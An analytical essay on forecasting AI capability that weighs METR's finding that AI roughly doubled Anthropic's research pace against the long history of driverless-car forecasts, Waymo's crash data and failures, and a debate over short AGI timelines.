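The best evidence that AI already contributes heavily to difficult, open-ended work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it extensive access to internal data on training, benchmark scores and computing use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential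 RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

This surprised informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. As recently as 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace due to AI.

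Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why researchers must be working much more than twice as fast if progress has doubled. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently training uses that power. Researchers improve only the efficiency. Suppose efficiency and computing power each used to contribute half of the growth in capability. If total growth doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

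Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as people. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress in efficiency varies with the square root of labour. Tripling it then takes nine times the labour:

progress in efficiency ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

With less extreme assumptions, Cotra gets a requirement of four times. Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but the agreement is weak evidence because the developers in the 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting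 well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Outsiders can't check the main finding. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its overall conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but its reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI were redacted. Even those who saw all the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

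The main public evidence is a chart of the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forum user redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that the points also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, some of the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain. A more important limitation for inferring general capability is that the index, if it resembles Epoch's public version, consists mostly of benchmarks that a program can mark. A doubled rate of progress on the index would then be a doubled rate on tasks that a program can check, even if AI did a great deal of open-ended work to achieve it.

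These doubts don't refute the finding. METR is independent of Anthropic and had better access than any previous outside evaluator, and even the low end of its range is an acceleration. The view that AI agents can't contribute to serious research is no longer tenable.

### Can weak judgement and large gains both be true?

When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it called the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The acceleration assessment includes that version of the model as "Model 3 Early". Anthropic likewise described Opus 5.5 as far from substituting for its scientists and engineers. A few weeks later, it told investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

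The obvious explanation is that people supply what the models lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

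Suppose a researcher used to spend 20% of the week choosing what to try and judging the results, and 80% writing code and running experiments. If agents do the second part ten times faster, the same work takes 28% of a week, a 3.6-fold speed-up that requires no judgement from the agents. If the agents worked instantly, the speed-up would be fivefold, because the researcher's own part would still take a fifth of a week.

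Cotra's first steps imply that progress at 1.3 times the old rate, the low end of METR's range, needs a labour speed-up of about 2.6. People could then still be doing nearly 40% of the old work at their old speed. The central estimate needs a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if the work people still do unaided used to take no more than a tenth of their time. Few researchers would describe their job like that, so if the tenfold figure is right, AI is probably speeding up some of the judgement too.

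Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which it says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, in a post that other METR staff disagree with, modelled what this implies for researchers. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each finished piece of work still needs the same amount of time on other tasks, then faster coding can at most double code output. Eightfold growth means either that the other tasks have sped up too, or that each finished piece now involves much more code. One commenter described the second possibility, saying that their team tested more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

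Testing more ideas can sometimes replace choosing them well. Suppose one in four of an expert's ideas works and the expert tries one a week, which gives about one success a month. If only one in fifty of an agent's ideas works but it can try 25 a day, it has a success about every two days. This works only if each trial uses few resources and quickly gives a clear result. A museum can't try 25 pricing schemes a day, but much of AI research meets these conditions, within the limits of the computing budget, because a researcher can often train a small model overnight and measure whether it improved.

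Another possibility is that the models Anthropic uses internally have better judgement than those that did badly on METR's judgement tasks. METR's November tests covered public models, and Anthropic had stronger unreleased ones. The public evidence can't rule this out, and it would fit the improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar within a year. But OpenAI's researchers also report that agents help them greatly while people still make the decisions, so human judgement is probably at least part of the explanation at both companies.

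How much people gain by delegating a task to an agent depends on how quickly they can check its work. OpenAI's agent succeeded 46% of the time on tasks that take about three hours. At that rate, a researcher who can check each result in 20 minutes, and who does the task by hand when the result is wrong, would spend an average of just under two hours on a three-hour task. If checking takes more than about 83 minutes, which is 46% of three hours, delegating the task wastes time. Checking a script with a good set of tests takes moments, but carefully checking advice on why families have stopped visiting a museum means going back to the staff and the visitor figures, which may take nearly as long as doing the analysis.

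## Driverless cars: the record on public roads

People have been testing the inference from the easy ends on driving for about forty years, longer than in most fields. Vehicles drove themselves along motorways in the 1980s, and slow driverless shuttles later carried passengers on short fixed routes. City streets seemed to lie between the two. A car has to be reliable before it drives alone because a bad turn across traffic can't be undone, whereas a researcher can discard an agent's bad code.

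### Early demonstrations

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Rodney Brooks was in the audience, and in a 2019 comment on his blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed* he still called the demonstration "monumental". Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck on the road at about the same time. In 1995 two of its researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way. They worked the accelerator and brake throughout, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so.

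Brooks describes a later shuttle trial on the seaside walkways of Glenelg, South Australia, in which two stewards rode with eight passengers "to ensure everything runs smoothly". A person was therefore ready to step in at both easy ends of the task distribution.

City driving also looked close to solved early on. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about a ride he took around 2014. A friend at the Google project that became Waymo took him through Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. Karpathy thought the technology was very close, but "it still took a long time."

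This ride was on ordinary city streets, so it was better evidence than a motorway run, but you can't learn much about reliability from a single ride. In 2019 Uber wanted its test cars to need a safety driver's help only once every 13 miles, and they were well short of that. If the need for help arose at random, a car that met Uber's target would still complete about 74% of four-mile rides without help, so most visitors would have a perfect ride in a car that wasn't safe without a safety driver.

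Karpathy calls this the demo-to-product gap, and describes closing it as a "march of nines". Going from 90% reliability to 99% takes a certain amount of work, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same amount again:

time needed ≈ years per nine × log₁₀(present failure rate ÷ acceptable failure rate)

He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there. At that pace, a car that fails on one ride in ten would need another 10 to 15 years to fail on only one in ten million. The formula is a rule of thumb, and each nine may not take the same amount of work, but it explains how an excellent ride in 2014 could come more than a decade before a dependable service.

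### Forecasts and what happened

Most of the forecasts in this table come from Brooks's post or the discussion below it.

| Forecast | What had happened by then |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | They still needed an attentive driver |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No such trip, even by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017: people will be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Drivers still had to stay awake |
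| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas that need no attention will be on the road in 2020 | None |
| Chris Urmson, as head of Google's project: his son won't need a driving licence, because driverless cars will be plentiful by 2020 | Waymo was just opening a small driverless service near Phoenix |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Waymo still had only about 2,000 in August 2025 |
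| Brooks, 2019: no Tesla taxis without a safety driver on 31 December 2020 | Correct |

Musk's record is especially poor, but Urmson, who had run the leading project, also predicted driverless cars far too early. By 2019 he was saying that they would enter the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks took this as an estimate for a car that could drive anywhere and in any weather. One commenter disagreed and quoted a fuller version of the statement, in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

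The commenter's reading fits Urmson's words better, and the first part of the forecast, the arrival of the technology, was about right. By the end of 2024 anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in Phoenix, San Francisco or Los Angeles. But Brooks was right to doubt the tens of thousands of vehicles, because Urmson badly overestimated how fast the technology would spread.

### Where a car may drive

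A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of places and conditions in which it may drive. A domain might cover certain streets in Phoenix, at any hour, except in heavy fog. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 4 car needs no human driver inside its domain, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's cars are at Level 4. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in June 2025 that he tended to avoid predicting when Level 5 would arrive.

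A developer can choose a domain that suits the car, then add a neighbourhood or a kind of weather and test again. Waymo entered city driving this way, working directly on small parts of it. Its success in San Francisco therefore doesn't show that success in cities could be inferred from motorway driving.

City streets are harder than motorways partly because they have more road users, each with more possible moves. If six road users near a junction each have three plausible next moves, there are 729 possible combinations, compared with four for two cars beside you on a motorway that can each stay in lane or change. City drivers also negotiate. Someone turning across traffic has to judge whether an oncoming driver will slow down, while that driver judges whether the car will turn. Cities also have more odd events, such as a street market or a firefighter's hose across the road.

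In one respect, though, cities are easier. A slow car can usually stop.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data page. They gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator's figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, so the service is less efficient than one would guess from the number of rides.

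The safety page compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
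| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% rarer, with 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road. Researchers then weight the human figures toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

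They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction is uncertain and may differ between cities, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The main papers behind this method appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Waymo staff wrote them. Insurance claims give a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did that study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either, although a company can't easily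 hide injury claims.

The largest gains came at junctions, which had looked like an especially hard part of city driving. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. They had 7 pedestrian injury crashes instead of the expected 93. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of driverless and human crashes from 2021 to 2024, supports the junction result. Rear-end collisions fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, probably because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

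Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate in San Francisco is only 1.2 times its Phoenix rate. Differences in how the two cities record crashes could explain some of this. Still, streets that are much more dangerous for people seem to be only slightly more dangerous for these cars, so human crash rates are a poor guide to which city will be hard for a machine.

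Analysts object that the record covers only urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car could beat it and still be worse than a careful, sober driver. Fatal crashes are also too rare for a firm comparison based on deaths alone.

### Motorways came last

The order in which Waymo expanded its service suggests that motorways are not an easy end for driverless taxis. It opened driverless rides on ordinary streets near Phoenix in 2020, but has offered them on California's motorways only since November 2025, according to Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. By November 2026 it had introduced motorway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

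Waymo has already had to withdraw from motorways twice. In May 2026 it stopped motorway rides after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and it began restoring them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Between those dates, it recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter closed lanes at motorway speed.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, two police cars were slowing traffic on another motorway so that a crew could clear debris. Human drivers stayed behind the police cars, but a Waymo moved into the passing lane and tried to pass.

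California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo said the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it suspended motorway rides in every market and continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

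Speed explains much of the difficulty. Under firm braking, a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 miles an hour and about 60 metres from 65. When its software cannot determine how to proceed, a car on a side street can stop and wait for help, but stopping in a motorway lane may itself cause a crash. Brooks predicted in 2019 that early services would mostly run where a car could stop whenever its software had this problem.

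In the early motorway demonstrations, a person dealt with whatever the machine couldn't. The demonstrations showed that motorways were easy for a car with an attentive driver, but not whether they were easy for a car alone. The first premise of the argument from the ends, that the system had mastered both ends, was therefore already weak.

Commercial choices may account for some of the five-year delay, since many taxi customers want short trips across town, but they don't explain the failures in construction zones. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as three cars did in one closure. Their failures are therefore far from independent, which is less often a problem with human drivers.

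Waymo's published crash comparison excludes motorways for both its cars and human drivers. So there is almost no public safety record for motorways, supposedly the easy part of the task distribution, despite a long one for other roads, supposedly the hard part.

### New cities

Each new city tests whether a driverless car's skill carries over to streets that resemble the old ones. Waymo starts with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its cars also need a detailed map of the area before they can carry passengers.

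Waymo's expansion has become much faster. Nearly four years passed between the first public driverless rides near Phoenix and the opening of the San Francisco service to everyone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the full opening of San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on a single day in October 2026. Later that month, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Waymo could hardly expand at that rate if it had to solve driving afresh in every city.

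The crash data also suggest that driving skill transfers to new cities. Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, after years of work elsewhere, and its injury rates there are close to those in the older cities. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, but even 1.7 is far below the human rate of 6.44. The five areas in the table account for all 271.3 million miles, so the cities Waymo opened in 2026 don't yet have a comparable record.

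Driving systems are much less reliable when they are moved to a new city without local preparation. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver on recordings of people driving in Boston, then tested it on scenarios from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its goal in only 42% of them.

They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, and filled it with copies of the driver. Each copy earned a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. The training also discouraged the driver from straying too far from the human habits it had learnt in Boston. After this practice it succeeded more than 90% of the time, although it had seen no recordings of people driving in Singapore.

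This is encouraging for expansion, because maps take much less work to obtain than thousands of hours of local driving. But each scenario lasted nine seconds, a hundredth of a fifteen-minute trip. The result also supports a fairly modest version of the inference, that a driver good in one city can become good in another after practising on the new city's roads.

Waymo has barely been tested in snow. Neither its safety data nor the human records it uses for comparison cover places with appreciable snowfall. In September 2026 it began opening rides to the public in Denver, which gets plenty of snow (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Snow hides lane markings, lengthens braking distances and changes where other people drive, so 271 million miles on clear roads are weak evidence of how Waymo's cars will perform in it. The winter of 2026–27 should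 provide much better evidence.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. This comes up every school day in a city, but a motorway demonstration or a business-park shuttle would not normally encounter it.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta appeared to show one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that officials in Austin recorded 19 violations and officials in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo told the regulator that it had fixed the software on all affected cars by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall in December. Waymo reported no collisions in the filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

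Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the defect could make a car pass a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping". This suggests that the cars often detected the bus but wrongly treated it as safe to pass. The usual rule for a stationary vehicle is to wait, check that the way is clear and drive round it. This works for delivery vans and broken-down cars, so a system can follow the rule thousands of times without learning that a school bus is an exception.

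On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's software fix. The fix may still have helped. The first investigation began only weeks before the update was complete, and Waymo's fleet drove many more miles afterwards, so a lower rate could still have produced more incidents. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also stresses that the inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed.

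Even so, this was a known problem with a clear rule, and incidents continued after the first correction. In the earlier taxi example, engineers fixed each kind of failure perfectly the first time it occurred. Real fixes may take several attempts, which makes the long tail even longer.

Both cities with school bus violations were relatively new to Waymo, and its injury rates are low in both. So most of the driving skill carried over, but the cars still broke a specific rule. An average crash rate would not have revealed these violations, because none of the cars involved had hit anyone.

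### A power cut and the people behind the cars

Driverless cars still depend on people. When a Waymo's software can't determine what to do, the car can stop and request help from a remote worker, who might tell it which lane to use or suggest a path. Karpathy suspects people are more involved than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as an all-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

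The cars had a rule for dead traffic lights, which are an ordinary fault, but they ran into trouble when thousands of lights went out at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. About four workers can keep up. If each car instead requests help once every two minutes, the company needs 250 workers. Testing a car at individual dark junctions would not reveal this problem, because it arises only when the whole fleet needs help at the same time.

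### Tesla and China

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The date Musk had given for having a million cars had passed more than four years earlier. In September 2026 the company started carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*).

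Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months. Nobody can turn that number into a crash rate or compare it with Waymo's without knowing how far the Cybercabs drove. Reported crashes also vary widely in severity. In one report from Dallas, a Tesla taxi hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

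Remote staff can cause crashes as well as prevent them. In July 2026 Tesla filed a report on an incident that it formally classified as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that repeated interventions by remote operators cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 autonomy. Motorhead is a critic of the company, but the question is fair. A car is still driving itself if a remote worker only answers the occasional query, but if someone steers it remotely through every difficult moment, its record partly reflects that person's driving.

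Motorhead also found that city streets made up 42% of the miles customers drove with Tesla's driver-assistance software in its October 2026 safety report, up from 36% a year earlier. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes with airbag deployments rose 186% on city streets and 160% on motorways from the same months of 2025. More driving accounts for much of both increases. Because these cars have a person at the wheel, the figures don't measure how well the software would drive alone.

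China has large driverless services too. Baidu's Apollo Go, which has carried passengers without a driver in Wuhan since 2022, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025. That figure is more than a year old, and the company has published much less than Waymo about how its crash rate compares with human drivers'. Still, the figure shows that more than one developer has run a regular driverless service in cities.

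### How late was the middle?

Someone who saw the 1987 autobahn run and expected driverless city taxis soon afterwards would have waited more than thirty years. Even Karpathy's perfect city ride came about ten years before the public could hail a driverless car anywhere in San Francisco. The task still isn't finished, and Karpathy won't call it done until self-driving works widely enough that people no longer need a licence. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or about 365 million an hour. At that rate, they drive as far in roughly 45 minutes as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver in total up to June 2026.

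Driverless taxis did arrive after the missed dates, so anyone who had concluded from the delays that they were a fantasy was also wrong. In 2019, one of Brooks's commenters called a fully autonomous car "sci-fi and fantasy". Within five years, members of the public were riding in cars with empty front seats, and those cars now injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Machine learning, good sensors, careful mapping and a great deal of testing were enough for a car to drive itself on city streets.

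The second reading deserves more weight in judging what machines can do, and the first in predicting when they will do it. Throughout the 1990s and 2000s, it was false that a car able to handle a motorway and a car park could already handle a city. The forecast that cars would come to handle cities was right, but its timing was off by a decade or more, which is long enough to ruin most companies that believed it.

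Many companies developing driverless cars failed or gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division, Apple cancelled its car, and in December 2024 General Motors ended the taxi service of Cruise, which investors had once valued at $30 billion. In 2023 Cruise had about 400 cars in San Francisco and looked like a close rival to Waymo. It was therefore much safer to predict that some company would make city driving work than to predict which one. Observers who look only at Waymo today will underestimate how uncertain the outcome was.

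### Driving as a guide to other fields

Brooks used driving to argue that human-level artificial intelligence must be far away. A human-level system could do everything a person can, including drive anywhere, so if driving anywhere is 30 to 50 years off, such a system must be at least that far off.

The logic is sound if "human-level" means able to do everything a human can. But Urmson's 30 to 50 years was how long he thought driverless cars would take to spread, including the time needed to build and sell them, so it is a weak estimate of when a machine will be *able* to drive anywhere. The argument also sets no limit on what AI can do before then, since a system can help prove theorems or write most of a company's code without being able to drive across Denver in a snowstorm.

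Driving is also an extreme case because each failure can do so much harm. Suppose a system adds a nine to its reliability every two years, going from 90% to 99%, for example, which is roughly Karpathy's figure for Tesla. A task that needs only 90% reliability becomes practical as soon as the first good demonstrations appear. One that needs 99.9% becomes practical four years later, and one that needs 99.99999% twelve years later. Driverless cars could therefore take a decade to become practical after the first good demonstrations, even if drafting emails with AI became practical almost immediately.

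Retries shorten the wait further. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts will succeed at least once in five tries 99% of the time, if the attempts are independent and something can reliably pick out the good one. In practice the gain is often smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. But a programmer with good tests can still use an agent that would be far too unreliable to drive a car, which gets only one attempt at each junction.

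Even so, some office work may be no easier to automate than driving. Karpathy argues that serious production software resembles driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Driving also has an advantage over many professions, because developers can record any number of competent drivers and a collision is obvious at once. Mistakes in open-ended advice come to light slowly, so a system learns very little even from those that do little harm.

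## Forecasts made from the ends

Most forecasts put the arrival of driverless cars too early. Since early 2025, most forecasts about language models have put advances too late, although many rest on a similar inference, from the tasks that AI systems have recently mastered to those they haven't.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 with Abram Demski, tried to spell that inference out. Both men study the risks of advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen thought that people who confidently expect artificial general intelligence soon were reasoning roughly as follows:

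1. AI systems keep succeeding at new kinds of task.
2. They may still do much worse at truly novel or creative ones.
3. But current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the successes keep spreading.

He asked what justifies the last step. He compared it to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after engineers invented several other technologies.

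Demski put the chance of general intelligence by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen thought the work companies like OpenAI were doing had less than a 4% chance of leading to it by then.

### New training methods

Demski argued that developers had already raised the limits on what models can learn, and could do so again. A model that only imitates human writing can't be expected to do much better than the people who wrote it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also learnt from people's ratings of its answers, so its limit was closer to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of September 2024 learnt from problems whose answers a program can check, so their limit is whatever anyone can test, which may be far above human ability.

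There were two major changes in four years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next four years is 86%. This is a good reason to expect new methods, but a much weaker reason to expect the next one to fix any particular weakness. The latest change also helped most on tasks whose answers a program can check, and those tasks are at an easy end of the distribution.

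Progress in mathematics has been faster than Demski's experience suggested. He reported in 2025 that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error, and that in newer models the errors only became harder to spot. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

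Benson-Tilsen had predicted that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or do insightful science on their own. Solving open problems isn't quite the same as inventing concepts, so these results don't necessarily refute him. But they show that models can do much more original work than their 2025 record suggested.

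### Unlimited retries

Mateusz, who attended a live debate between the two, objected that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness anyone named, but should still expect further weaknesses that nobody had named. Demski answered that capability researchers can try again when a model fails at a task, whereas in AI safety the first problem that researchers miss may be fatal.

This is a good argument that developers will eventually succeed if the weaknesses are finite and someone can fix each one, but it doesn't show how long that will take. If twenty weaknesses remain and each takes four months to fix, one team working through them in order needs almost seven years, while ten teams working in parallel need eight months. Retrying also requires someone to notice the failure, which may take a year for a consultant's advice.

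### Abilities that matter for AI research

Demski also argued that models don't have to improve at everything, because if they get good enough at AI research, they can help fix their remaining weaknesses. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that leads to general intelligence. He thought this research depended on rare ideas, which people don't have ten times as often just because they have ten times as much free time.

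*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 forum post, called this kind of argument circular. Faster trial and error with current methods brings general intelligence closer only if those methods can lead to it, which is the point in dispute.

AI research has since sped up more than most forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled to calculate that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

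This supports Demski's claim that models can become very useful for AI research while still having obvious weaknesses elsewhere. But Benson-Tilsen had explicitly set aside the question of how fast companies could do what they were already doing. METR's estimate also concerns progress on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It is still unclear whether faster progress on those tasks will soon produce systems with good judgement.

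Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI systems will be so good at research that a company would choose them over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, AI typically has the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026.

That figure is inferred from the overall pace of progress. METR's and Epoch's direct tests of judgement and invention that same autumn were less encouraging, although they didn't cover Anthropic's unreleased models. The forecast therefore depends on an ability in the middle of the distribution that nobody has measured well.

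### Benchmarks and gaps

The same group had already developed a way to forecast abilities that benchmarks don't measure. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, predicts when AI will be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", has five steps:

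1. Choose a benchmark that resembles the real job. The forecasters chose RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research.
2. Forecast when models will saturate it, or score close to the maximum.
3. List the gaps between the benchmark and the job. Real projects take longer, involve much more code and give less useful feedback, and the AI must also be fast and cheap.
4. Estimate how long each gap would take to close at the recent pace of progress, and allow some time for gaps that nobody has thought of.
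5. Add up the times, then adjust for changes in the pace, including any speed-up from AI itself.

For example, suppose models saturate the benchmark at the end of 2025, and four gaps remain that would each take a year at the old pace. If research now runs 1.6 times as fast, the four gaps take two and a half years, and the forecast is mid-2028. If the forecasters have overlooked a gap that would take five years at the old pace, their forecast is about three years too early.

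This method is much better than arguing straight from the benchmark, because it accounts for the work that remains after saturation. The main objection is that the gaps are, by definition, abilities that nobody measures. Once researchers can measure an ability easily, they turn it into a benchmark and developers train their models to do well on it. For the gaps that remain, nobody knows how far models have to go or how fast they are improving. Forecasters who assume that gaps close as fast as benchmark scores rise will probably be too optimistic.

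Benson-Tilsen made a related point about benchmarks. They usually consist of short, similar tasks with a clear measure of success, which makes them easy to build but less informative about general intelligence.

"By definition" is a little too strong, because researchers can measure some gaps, but slowly and at considerable expense. METR did this when it asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code. Such reviews are too slow to train a model on, but they can show once or twice a year whether a gap is closing.

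Forecasters may also leave gaps off the list. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job needs, so they discover more gaps after the original ones have closed. It replies that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would fall far short of the goal. But it concedes that people once wrongly thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess.

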